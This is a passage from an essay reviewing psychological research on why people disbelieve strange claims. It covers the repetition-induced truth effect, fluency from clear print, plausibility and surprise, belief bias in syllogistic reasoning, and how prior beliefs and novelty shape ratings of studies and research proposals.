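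But the effect of print was small, about 0.13 standard deviations, and the correction by Ye and colleagues doesn't apply to it because they included only experiments on repetition. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020) tested print and repetition together in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*. Participants first rated how interesting they found 28 trivia statements. They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of the earlier ones, so that only the meaning was repeated. Half of each kind appeared in clear print and half in print barely distinguishable from its background. Some participants judged whether each statement was true, and others whether it looked pretty or ugly.

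Repetition raised truth ratings from 4.09 to 4.52 on a six-point scale, and clear print raised them from 4.26 to 4.36. In a second experiment, participants did not learn which question they had to answer until the statement had vanished, so they had to attend to both its content and its appearance. Repetition then raised truth ratings by 0.82 points and clear print by 0.24. Print therefore affected the ratings in both experiments, but repetition had about four times as much effect in the first and more than three times as much in the second (own arithmetic).

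The ratings of appearance rule out the explanation that the difference in print was too weak. Clear print raised these ratings by a full point in the first experiment and by 1.28 points in the second, while repetition hardly affected them. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people distinguish perceptual ease (how easily they can see the words) from conceptual ease (how easily they can grasp the meaning) and rely mostly on the kind that suits the question. They add that print may matter more when people have no better cue, as in the 1999 experiment, where nothing had been repeated.

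Print that people could barely read lowered a statement's truth rating by at most a quarter of a point. This weakens the simplest version of the idea that people disbelieve strange claims because they are hard to process, in which any kind of difficulty would reduce belief. The idea could still hold for difficulty in making sense of a claim's content.

### What people take ease to mean

There is no obvious reason why ease of processing should suggest truth rather than falsehood, so psychologists have tried to explain why it does. Some propose that ease is pleasant and that the pleasure makes people judge a statement favourably. Christian Unkelbach proposed in 2007 that people learn the connection because true statements tend to be easier to process in everyday life. Reber and Unkelbach argue that judging truth by ease is reliable as long as most of the statements a person hears are true.

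If people learned to associate easy processing with truth, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach trained participants on statements that were obviously true or false. In one group, every statement in clear print was true, such as "A day has 24 h", and every statement in faint print was false, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold". When these participants then judged obscure statements, they called those in clear print true more often, as people usually do. In the other group, the clear statements were false and the faint ones true, and participants later called faint statements true more often. In a further experiment, people given this reversed training with print judged repeated statements as less true than new ones, although the training had not involved repetition.

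Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, point out two features of the training that make it hard to tell how people learned. Participants could have answered the easy questions from knowledge, without attending to the print. True statements are also easier to process than false ones to begin with, so the difference in ease between clear and faint statements was larger when the clear ones were true. Scholl and colleagues therefore used only true statements that hardly anyone could judge. In their first experiment, 88 students judged 56 of them and received rigged feedback. According to the feedback, going by the clarity of the print was always right for some students and useless for others. Across five experiments, people relied more on ease when it had served them well than when it had misled them.

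People who learn to treat one kind of ease as a sign of falsehood don't extend that rule to other kinds as freely as Unkelbach's further experiment suggested. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found that the rule was harder to teach through repetition than through how easy the print was to read. Participants who had learned it from print and then saw statements that varied in both print and repetition applied it only to the print, and still treated repetition as a sign of truth. People may need more than one session to unlearn a lifelong habit of trusting what they have heard before.

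Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, looked for a case where everyday experience had already taught people to link ease of processing with falsehood instead of truth. They reasoned that people associate social media with widely shared falsehoods, so they asked 49 participants whether each of 40 statements had been used as fake news on social media. Participants said yes to 52% of the statements they had seen a few minutes earlier and to 42% of the new ones, and a larger second experiment gave the same result. When a third experiment asked only whether statements were false, without mentioning social media, participants called repeated statements false less often than new ones.

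If ease simply made people feel favourable, repetition shouldn't have increased accusations of fakery, and if it strengthened every judgement, it should also have increased the answer "false". The learned-cue account predicted both results. But the participants were judging whether a statement had been used as fake news, which depends partly on whether it had circulated. A statement that feels familiar seems more likely to have circulated, so someone could answer yes without taking ease as a sign of falsehood.

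Unkelbach and Rom offered a different explanation in 2017, the referential theory. A statement's words refer to things a person has in memory, such as Verdi and a particular opera, and these memories are more or less closely linked. People judge a statement true if its words have references in memory and those references fit together. Repeating the statement creates or strengthens the links, so the references fit together better the next time.

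In an experiment supporting the referential theory, people who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera responded faster to the sentence "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi", since the two sentences shared much of their wording. But they believed it less, although it is true. If belief depended on ease alone, they would have believed it more. According to the referential theory, they believed it less because it contradicted the link they had just made between Verdi's last opera and *Othello*.

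Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand, and that only ease of understanding affects whether people judge it true. They argue that ease of understanding includes fitting a statement to what one already knows, the process Unkelbach and Rom describe. Hassan and Barber similarly combine the two accounts, proposing that coherent links produce the ease.

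The reply keeps ease in the explanation, but if conceptual ease includes how well a statement fits existing knowledge, then disbelieving a claim because it is conceptually difficult is very close to disbelieving it because it is implausible. The two explanations of felt absurdity would then differ mainly in how they treat mental associations that provide no evidence, such as those an experimenter creates by showing the same sentence twice.

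### A bonus for the familiar or a penalty for the unfamiliar

The truth effect is a difference between repeated and new statements, and such a difference can arise in two ways. People might believe repeated statements more than they otherwise would, or believe new ones less. Only the latter would be a disfluency penalty. To separate them, one needs a baseline, which can be the average rating of new statements on a list that contains nothing else. Call this N, and let R and M be the average ratings of the repeated and the new statements on a mixed list. Then

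truth effect = R − M = (R − N) + (N − M)

The first bracket is the bonus for familiarity and the second is the penalty for unfamiliarity.

Participants in the 1977 experiment had seen none of the statements before the first session, so their ratings in that session give a rough baseline. In later sessions, new statements appeared among repeated ones, but their ratings stayed about the same. The whole effect therefore came from participants rating repeated statements as more likely to be true. The experiment with coloured print supports the same conclusion, because participants judged the harder-to-read statements true at chance level and the easier ones above it.

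Neither result is decisive. An experiment that detects no change may have missed a small one, and participants may have grown more or less generous in their ratings between sessions. The harder colours used in 1999 were only moderately hard to read, so a penalty might have appeared with less legible ones. Chance is also a doubtful baseline, because people who know nothing about a statement don't necessarily call it true half the time.

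People also seem to respond to ease that surprises them. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams in which people read real words, invented words that are easy to pronounce, such as "hension", and invented words that are hard to pronounce, such as "stofwus". They later had to say which items they had seen before. They made the most false claims of recognition about words like "hension". If ease alone created a feeling of familiarity, they should have made this mistake most often with real words, which were the easiest to read. People expect real words to be easy to read, but they are surprised when an invented word reads smoothly, and they apparently explained this by supposing that they had seen the word before.

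That experiment concerned memory, but Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern for truth in 2008. Easy statements gained the most credibility when they followed a run of moderately easy ones. By the same logic, difficulty should count against a claim mainly when it is unexpected, though this is an inference, since Hansen and colleagues measured the gain from surprising ease and not the loss from surprising difficulty. Readers expect a sentence about quantum gravity to be hard, so they may forgive the difficulty, and a sentence about stones falling from the sky contains no hard words. The penalty would be largest for a claim that looks ordinary and then turns out to be confusing, and most claims that people find absurd don't fit that description well.

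If the effect of repetition depends on contrast, it should shrink when nothing on a list stands out. For this reason, Hassan and Barber, citing 2009 work by Dechêne and colleagues, mixed old and new statements. Some other researchers have reported smaller effects when one group sees only repeated statements and another only new ones. Ye and colleagues found an average effect of 0.17 for such designs, against 0.38 when the same people saw both kinds. But the first figure rests on five measurements, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, so it is compatible with no effect and with one larger than 0.38.

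Which belief is mistaken depends on whether familiarity raises confidence or unfamiliarity lowers it. Suppose two claims each deserve odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, and someone has heard the first many times and the second never. If familiarity doubles the odds, that person gives the first claim 33% and the second 20% (own arithmetic). The second claim looks weak by comparison, but the person should lower their confidence in the first. If unfamiliarity halves the odds instead, the person gives the familiar claim 20% and the unfamiliar one 11%. Only in this case would they have reason to take the unfamiliar claim more seriously.

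## Unfamiliar, hard to process and implausible are different things

The experiments on repetition and print used statements that were new to the participants but not strange. Nobody laughs at the claim that a giraffe's gestation period is 425 days, which Hassan and Barber included among their trivia. It is unfamiliar, easy to read and plausible. "The Earth is a perfect square" is just as easy to read and, since hardly anyone ever says it, about as unfamiliar, yet people reject it at once. A few cases pull the three properties apart, at least for a typical adult:

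| Claim | Familiar | Easy to process | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A giraffe's gestation period is 425 days | no | yes | yes |
| Osorno is in Chile (in pale yellow print) | no | no | yes |
| E = mc² | yes | no | yes |
| The Moon is made of cheese | yes | yes | no |
| The Earth is a perfect square | no | yes | no |

People disbelieve the last two claims and readily accept the others. Many people who have seen Einstein's equation hundreds of times couldn't say what it means, but they believe it because they trust physicists.

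Most absurd claims are also unfamiliar, but the old stories of stones falling from the sky were an exception. They clashed with what Stütz believed about the sky, and he called them fairy tales. He already knew the stories, and they were easy to understand, so neither unfamiliarity nor difficulty explains his reaction.

### Claims that are hard to imagine

People who find a claim absurd often say they can't imagine it, but being hard to imagine is different from being unfamiliar, hard to process or implausible. An elephant outrunning a cheetah is easy to picture, yet the idea is absurd. Few people doubt the distance to the nearest star, although nobody can picture it. Films have made robot uprisings easy to picture without providing evidence of how probable they are.

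Hanson's post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* starts from a dispute about political forecasting. One writer found it "easy to imagine" that middle-class anxiety would define American politics for the next twenty years. Will Wilkinson replied that it is also easy to imagine that the Kaiser won the First World War. Hanson asks whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine.

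Psychologists had already found that imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when it was later offered to them. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can picture it.

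That explanation also implies that people who struggle to picture something should think it less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) found that imagining a disease could raise or lower people's estimates of their chance of catching it, depending on how easy the disease was to picture.

This comes closer to felt absurdity than anything in the experiments on print, because the difficulty comes from the event rather than the sentence describing it. But the difficulty of picturing a disease is weak evidence of how common it is. A commenter on Hanson's post calls the inability to imagine something an argument from a failed search. The strength of such an argument depends on how good the search was. An engineer's failure to imagine a solution after years of work on a problem is some evidence that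 none exists, but a passer-by's failure is hardly any.

### What felt absurdity may consist of

Cognitive scientists have studied plausibility and surprise more than absurdity, and a feeling of absurdity probably involves both. Connell and Keane (2006), in *A model of plausibility*, propose that a scenario is plausible to the extent that it fits what a person already knows. For example, someone who reads "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" infers that the pin burst the balloon, then compares this with past experience of pins and balloons and finds that it fits. Their computer model imitates this process using a store of commonsense knowledge.

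In an earlier thesis, Connell (2004) divides the judgement into two stages. People first comprehend the description by building a representation of what it describes, then assess how well that representation fits their knowledge. Faint print and long words cause difficulty in the first stage. "The Earth is a perfect square" is easy to comprehend but implausible, because in the second stage people find that it conflicts with what they know.

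Connell and Keane (2004) tested whether a scenario seems more plausible when its words go together smoothly. They varied how the events in pairs of sentences were connected and how strongly the words were associated in ordinary language. People rated pairs highest when one event caused the other, followed by pairs linked through an attribute of a thing, pairs linked only in time, and unrelated pairs. The association between the words had no reliable effect on the ratings. In Connell's thesis, wording does have some influence on the process of judging plausibility, so it may affect how quickly people judge but not what they conclude.

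Absurdity must involve more than poor fit with experience, because people accept many events that almost never happen. Every lottery draw produces a combination that had one chance in millions, yet people don't find the result absurd. Foster and Keane's *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others* (2015) describes surprise as a person's sense of how much mental work it would take to explain an event. Someone who comes home to find the television gone will think of burglary at once, but would struggle to explain why only the lid of the kettle was missing, though both events are rare.

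In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (2013), Foster and Keane ran two experiments in which people rated how surprising they found the outcomes of simple stories. They then tested the theory in eight more experiments. Foster and Keane varied both the kind of outcome and the task. Maguire, Maguire and Keane also found in 2011 that surprise depends on whether people have a ready explanation, however probable they think the event is.

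If felt absurdity is partly a sense that nothing one knows could explain a claim, one new fact can quickly remove it. The idea that water could stay in an upturned glass seems ridiculous until someone mentions a powder that turns water into gel. The listener now knows how the claim could be true, even though they haven't heard it more often or in clearer words.

This theory treats surprise as a feeling of difficulty, but that doesn't clearly support the view that people disbelieve strange claims because they are hard to process. The difficulty of explaining a claim, unlike the difficulty of reading it, often bears on whether it is true. If a person knows a subject well and none of the causes they know of could produce an event, the event probably didn't happen.

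The two kinds of difficulty also call for different remedies. Repetition makes a sentence easier to read but doesn't show how the claim could be true, so it should do little to persuade people who reject the claim because they can't explain it. A good explanation should persuade them much more, though a bad one may work nearly as well, since imagining or explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely whether or not the explanation is right.

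### Difficulty as a result of disbelief

Absurd claims may also feel hard to process because people disbelieve them. *Truth feels easy* (Nahon, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments with 712 participants in total. In the first, people judged true statements easier to read than false ones. The second, a preregistered replication with a large sample, found this only for statements that participants knew to be true or false.

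Two further experiments used arithmetic instead of statements. Participants rated correct calculations as easier to read and to listen to than incorrect ones. In the last experiment, truth affected ease independently of a statement's familiarity. These ratings are reports of how easy something felt, and some participants may have rated whatever they agreed with favourably. But the pattern for unknown statements is hard to explain unless belief itself changes the rating.

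The 1999 experiment with coloured print showed that ease can produce belief, and Nahon and colleagues show that belief can produce a feeling of ease. We therefore can't tell from a correlation between difficulty and disbelief which came first. Someone in Stütz's position would probably have found a report of falling stones hard to process because he was already sure that stones don't fall from the sky, so the difficulty would have given him no further reason to doubt the report.

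When a claim feels difficult because it clashes with what a person already knows, treating the difficulty as additional evidence counts the same knowledge twice. Suppose the person's knowledge gives the claim odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. If they then halve the odds because the claim feels difficult, the probability falls to about 5%, although they have learned nothing new. This second reduction is the disfluency penalty. The original low odds were justified to the extent that the knowledge was sound.

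### Repeating absurd statements

Experiments that repeat an absurd statement avoid this problem of direction, because the experimenter decides which statements become familiar. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed people fake news headlines as they had appeared on Facebook. Seeing a headline once before raised its perceived accuracy, both in the same session and a week later, though people still mostly disbelieved the headlines. But repeating claims as absurd as a square Earth made no difference to their perceived accuracy. The researchers concluded that repetition makes a statement seem more accurate only if the statement is at least slightly plausible.

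The scale may have hidden an effect. In a follow-up with 492 people, the eight least believable statements had average ratings between 1.02 and 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 4. Nearly everyone chose the lowest answer, and someone whose disbelief had weakened slightly would still choose it.

Theories of the truth effect also made conflicting predictions for such statements. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, describe two ways people could combine knowledge and ease of processing. In the first, people judge by what they know, and by ease only if they know nothing relevant. In the second, they sometimes judge by ease whatever they know, and otherwise use their knowledge. Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that the second version better fitted judgements of statements such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which people believed more after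 repetition even though most knew they were false.

Some invented figures show that neither version works for a square Earth. Suppose ease leads people to answer "true" 10% of the time, 99% of people know the Earth isn't square, and those with nothing else to go on guess. If people consult knowledge first, repetition raises the share who answer "true" from 0.5% to only 0.55%. If they go by ease first, it raises the share to about 10%, a larger gain than the 5 points it would add to a statement nobody knows anything about (own arithmetic). The first version can't account for the Atlantic Ocean example, and the second predicts that repetition raises belief in absurd statements most.

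In 2019 Fazio, Rand and Pennycook proposed a model in which repetition makes every statement feel truer by the same amount. They tested it on 503 people, using 80 statements that ranged from ones almost everybody rejects to ones almost everybody accepts. Participants first rated how interesting they found half of the statements, then judged whether each of the 80 was true. They called 52% of the repeated statements true and 48% of the new ones. The gain was largest for statements that divided opinion and disappeared for those that almost everybody rejects or accepts.

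Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, turned the proposal into an explicit formula. A person's impression of a claim varies from moment to moment around some typical value, and the person answers "true" whenever the impression is above a threshold. In simplified notation,

P("true") = Φ(z + s)

where z is the distance of the claim's typical value from the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the momentary variation. The shift due to repetition is s, which is 0 for a new claim. The function Φ gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

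If repetition moves every claim 0.2 along the inner scale, people will call a wholly ambiguous claim, with a z of 0, true 50% of the time when it is new and Φ(0.2), or about 58%, of the time when it is familiar. For an absurd claim with a z of −2.5, the rate rises from Φ(−2.5), about 0.6%, to Φ(−2.3), about 1.1%. The same shift carries far more judgements over the threshold in the thick middle of the bell curve than in its thin tail.

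Aktepe and Heck's estimates from two sets of data correspond to shifts of 0.14 and 0.32, which lie on either side of the 0.2 in this example. The resulting percentages of "true" answers are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Claim | New | Shift of 0.14 | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous (z = 0) | 50% | 55% | 58% | 63% |
| Doubtful (z = −1) | 16% | 19% | 21% | 25% |
| Absurd (z = −2.5) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.5% |

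The shift of 0.2 raises the odds of a "true" answer slightly more for the absurd claim (about 1.7 times) than for the ambiguous one (about 1.4 times; own arithmetic). These multipliers are the factor d in the mixed version of Bayes' rule, and both are within the upper limit of about 2 suggested by the average truth effect. The absurd claim is still rarely judged true because its odds started at 1 to 160.

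The evidence that the shift is the same for all claims is good but not conclusive. Fazio and colleagues had considered three alternatives, in which the shift grows with plausibility, shrinks with it, or is largest for claims of middling plausibility. In the last case, repetition would add nothing to claims that fewer than about 16% of people call true (own arithmetic), so it wouldn't make absurd claims more believable. Aktepe and Heck calculate that the original test would have detected this pattern, if real, only 12% of the time for a small shift and 39% for a moderate one.

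They therefore fitted all four versions directly. The 2019 data were about 56 times more probable if the shift was constant than if it was largest in the middle, and a second dataset favoured the constant shift by a factor of more than 1,000. The first figure depends heavily on the size of shift assumed beforehand for each version. When Aktepe and Heck made the same assumption for all four, it fell below 2, and in one case the data favoured the shift that was largest in the middle. They also note that no experiment can establish the exact shape of the curve connecting inner belief with answers. With a different but equally reasonable curve, repetition would seem to have a larger inner effect on extreme claims than on ambiguous ones.

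Lacassagne and colleagues tested absurd claims more directly. They took the 16 least plausible statements from the 2019 experiment, such as "Benjamin Franklin lived 150 years". At most a fifth of people had called each of them true. In the preregistered experiment, 232 Americans saw eight of these statements five times each and rated how interesting they were. They then judged the truth of all 16 on a scale from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true), which could show small changes that a choice between "true" and "not true" would miss.

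New statements received an average rating of −43.57 and repeated ones −41.21. The 2.36-point gain was statistically clear, with an effect size of 0.28 standard deviations. This counts against the version of the model in which such statements gain nothing from repetition. But Lacassagne and colleagues changed both the number of repetitions and the scale, so they can't tell which change made the effect visible.

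Only 53% of participants rated the repeated statements as truer than the new ones. Another 19% showed no difference, and they put almost everything at the very bottom of the scale, with an average rating of −49.7. The remaining 28% rated the repeated statements as less true. Lacassagne and colleagues suggest that some of these people may take familiarity as a sign of falsehood, as participants did when they judged fake news on social media.

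Some people may distrust what they have heard before, but each person judged only eight statements of each kind, so chance alone would produce some negative scores. A single bell curve with the observed average and spread would put about 38% of people below zero (own arithmetic). The data therefore don't require a separate group of distrustful people.

### Outlandish claims and ordinary errors

People can find two claims equally false but not equally absurd. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) used pairs of such claims. Béna and colleagues had earlier found that repetition increased belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories. But their participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible to begin with, and the latent model predicts a smaller visible effect for less plausible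 claims.

Bowes and Fazio therefore matched 36 conspiracy statements with 36 false trivia statements that people had rated almost equally plausible. For example, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), people had rated the claim that vaccines contain tiny devices for mind-control experiments 1.62, and the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land 1.65. Accepting the hurricane claim would require a reader to change one definition, while accepting the vaccine claim would require them to change their mind about doctors, regulators and what electronics can do, and would still leave much unexplained.

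In the experiment, 296 people saw half the statements and then judged all of them. Repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy statements from 2.83 to 2.91 and that of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between the two gains was not significant in the planned analysis (p = 0.061), and Bowes and Fazio conclude that repetition affects both kinds of claim similarly.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The gain for trivia was nearly twice as large, and an additional analysis of individual ratings found a small but significant difference. Bowes and Fazio report that their study had only a 41% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed. A further analysis favoured equal effects, but only by a factor of 1.72. Participants also rated most of the conspiracy statements close to 3 on average, which is far from absurd. The results show that outlandish claims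 benefit from repetition, though possibly somewhat less than ordinary errors do.

Other claims in the same setting can also change how plausible a claim seems. *Blatantly false news increases belief in news that is merely implausible* reports five preregistered experiments with 5,476 participants. People who saw a larger proportion of blatantly false headlines were more inclined to believe unrelated headlines that were false but less obviously so. Those unrelated headlines were no more familiar or better supported than before. People seem to judge implausibility partly by comparison, so a claim can seem more or less plausible to someone even when their prior knowledge stays the same.

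### How much disbelief familiarity can remove

The absurd statements started 43.57 points from the middle of the scale, and five readings moved them 2.36 points towards it. Familiarity therefore removed about a twentieth of the distance between near-certain disbelief and having no opinion. The latent model gives a similar result, with shifts of 0.14 to 0.32 amounting to between a twentieth and an eighth of the 2.5 standard deviations that separate the absurd claim from the threshold (own arithmetic).

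Bringing the absurd claim to 50% would take a shift 12.5 times as large as the 0.2 for one earlier reading. On the logarithmic curve that Hassan and Barber fitted to ambiguous trivia, that would require about 5,800 readings (own arithmetic). Their data stop at 27 readings, so the figure only indicates the scale, but it suggests that repetition alone won't make an ordinary person believe that the Earth is square.

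These figures are an upper limit on the disfluency penalty that repetition can reveal. If part of the gain is a bonus for familiar claims, the penalty on unfamiliar ones is even smaller. Most of the disbelief in absurd claims must have another source, most likely their poor fit with what people know.

The effect can still matter across a population. In the worked example, the share of people who call the absurd claim true rises by about 0.45 percentage points, which would be about 450,000 people in a population of 100 million (own arithmetic). That matters for predicting how many people will accept a rumour, but it makes almost no difference to someone deciding whether to trust their own sense of absurdity.

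The limit applies to claims like those in these experiments, which contradict firm and correct knowledge. Participants knew the shape of the Earth and had a fair idea of how long people live. In 1790 nobody knew as much about what exists in space, and some educated people were less sure than Stütz that stones can't fall from the sky. One more hearing raises a claim that starts at 16% to about 21%, and familiarity then accounts for more of the difference between doubt and an open mind.

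## How novel ideas and unbelievable conclusions are judged

The claim that the Earth is a perfect square comes with no support, but outside the laboratory strange claims usually come with an argument, a study or a proposal that people also have to judge. People may then judge an idea less favourably because they dislike the risk of backing it, as well as because it is hard to process or seemed unlikely from the start. Risk can't explain the results of logic puzzles, though, because nobody loses anything by accepting a conclusion in them.

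### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, though hardly anyone believes this conclusion. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, which nearly everyone believes, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette.

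Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave such arguments to 120 students in three experiments, mostly inside short newspaper-like passages. They told the students to assume that the information was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. Across the three experiments, students accepted the following percentages of arguments (own arithmetic, weighted by the number of students):

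| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Belief bias is the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions one already believes. In one study, students rejected 44% of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, although the conclusions were far from absurd. Other students had rated them, on average, only about a point below the middle of a seven-point believability scale.

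Students were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable. They accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones by 46 percentage points when the conclusions were unbelievable, but by only 18 points when they were believable. We would expect the opposite if unbelievable arguments were simply harder to process, or if people handled factual material more easily, as other researchers had suggested. Simplifying the text didn't remove the bias either. In the second experiment, 16 students read only the premises instead of a whole passage, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, though with groups this small only a large difference would have shown up.

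In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016), 157 participants were slower and less accurate when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion. In such cases the conflict with belief causes the difficulty, as it may have when people found false sums harder to read.

Evans and colleagues also had 48 students think aloud. When given a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, students accepted the conclusion 30% of the time if they mentioned only the conclusion, and 70% of the time if they worked from the premises to the conclusion. Students chose their own approach, so better reasoners may have been more likely to start with the premises. Still, a strange conclusion seems to lose much of its disadvantage when people reach it by following the argument.

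### Worse reasoning or a stricter standard

Psychologists disagree about whether belief changes how well people reason or only how readily they say "valid". The first possibility has a simple form. Suppose people either see whether an argument is valid or see nothing and guess. Let r be the proportion of arguments they see through, and g the probability that they guess "valid". Then they accept

valid arguments: r + (1 − r)g
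invalid arguments: (1 − r)g

The model estimates how often students reasoned correctly, r, by subtracting the rate at which they accepted invalid arguments from the rate at which they accepted valid ones. By this estimate, they reasoned correctly about 46% of the arguments with unbelievable conclusions and 18% of those with believable ones, so believing a conclusion made their reasoning worse. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two possible explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The first is selective scrutiny, in which people check the logic only when the conclusion is unbelievable. The second is that people misunderstand logical necessity and accept a believable conclusion that the premises merely allow.

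Judgements of validity might instead work like the judgements of truth in Aktepe and Heck's model, with people saying "valid" when an argument's apparent strength passes a threshold. Suppose the strength of invalid arguments follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the strength of valid arguments follows one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.7. With the threshold at −0.55 for believable conclusions and 1.28 for unbelievable ones, this model reproduces all four percentages in the table to within about a point (own arithmetic). In this model, students can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well for both kinds of conclusion, but they apply a stricter standard when the conclusion is unbelievable.

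Each model has four adjustable numbers to fit four percentages, so either can fit the data. To choose between them, researchers also ask people how confident they are in each answer. They treat each level of confidence as a separate threshold and plot the share of valid arguments accepted at that threshold against the share of invalid ones. The model of seeing or guessing predicts that the points form a straight line, while the model of graded strength predicts a curve.

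In 2010, Dube and colleagues plotted how often people accepted valid arguments against how often they accepted invalid ones, and found a curve rather than the straight line an older model predicted. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they concluded that believable conclusions make people more willing to accept arguments, and that the usual analysis of percentages had been inappropriate. Defenders of the older model replied that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments. Trippas and colleagues found in 2013 that belief always changed people's willingness to say "valid", and that it also changed their accuracy under some conditions, such as when people of higher cognitive ability had unlimited time for complex arguments.

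If people set a higher threshold for accepting unbelievable conclusions, the percentages they accept change in the same way as if every argument for those conclusions seemed weaker to them. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* sets out both accounts. In *Belief bias is response bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) favour the higher threshold. If they are right, people can still recognise a good argument for a conclusion they find unbelievable, but they want a stronger one before they accept it.

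In the worked example, the threshold for unbelievable conclusions is about 1.8 standard deviations higher than for believable ones. Estimates of how far repetition shifts an impression ranged from 0.14 to 0.32. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but prior belief seems to matter several times more than familiarity.

In the experiment, raising the threshold was a mistake, because half of the arguments were valid among those with believable conclusions and among those with unbelievable ones. In ordinary life, people aren't told to assume that the premises are true. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so someone who is sure that the conclusion is false has a reason to reject the argument as a whole, even if they can't find what is wrong with it, but not a reason to call it invalid.

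### Studies that disagree with the reader

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found that advanced graduate students in the sciences rated research reports as better when the results agreed with their beliefs, and that this effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. Koehler then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the controversy over whether extrasensory perception exists.

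*Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post, describes a survey in which Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. Each received a made-up report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to pick up information from a "sender" in another place. The report described either a good or a bad method, for example in how the experimenters randomised the trials and kept the two people apart, and either a positive or a negative result. Both groups rated studies higher when the results supported their own view. The sceptics did so slightly more, but the difference was not significant at the usual level. Only about 39 sceptics replied, or roughly ten for each version of the report (own arithmetic), so the survey can't show which group was more biased.

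Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the lower ratings, because people who join parapsychological or sceptical organisations have presumably heard a lot about telepathy. A result can also receive a lower rating without being absurd. A parapsychologist who marks down a failed telepathy experiment is rejecting a result that most scientists would find ordinary.

Students did not harshly criticise studies that disagreed with their beliefs. *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students' Reasoning* reports Koehler's explanation that scientists tend to assume a study was done properly when they agree with it and become sceptical when they don't. If so, much of the difference in how students judged the studies comes from leniency towards agreeable results.

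Comparing opposing camps also helps to separate difficulty from belief. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* asked 662 people (calculated here from the reported statistics) who did or did not believe that violent video games have harmful effects to each rate two studies, one that found an effect and one that didn't. Believers gave the study with an effect 4.71 and the other 3.21, while sceptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15. If one report had been harder to read, both camps should have marked it down. Difficulty could produce this pattern only if it depended on the reader's beliefs.

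In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people what they expected a study to find before they read the report. Participants whose expectations the study confirmed rated its methods more highly and found its results more important and more interesting. If the people who allocate research money react the same way, unexpected ideas are at a disadvantage for funding.

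### Novel research proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied how novel ideas are judged in a real competition for research money at an American medical school. The school received 150 short proposals for research on diseases of the hormonal system. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished medical scientists from its faculty and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities. Evaluators rated each proposal's likely impact on patients, care or research from 1 to 10, and the average was 5.7.

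To measure novelty, a librarian assigned each proposal keywords from the standard vocabulary that medical libraries use to index articles. The researchers then calculated what fraction of the possible keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the biomedical literature. A proposal with 12 keywords, for example, has 66 pairs. They ranked the proposals by this fraction and controlled for the topic, the applicant's publication record and proposal features such as length. These controls were available for only 689 of the scores, all for proposals from within the university.

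The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (standard error 0.64), so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.9 points (own arithmetic). A straight line is a crude summary, however, because scores rose with novelty at low levels and most of the fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Evaluators seem to have liked some novelty but disliked a lot of it.

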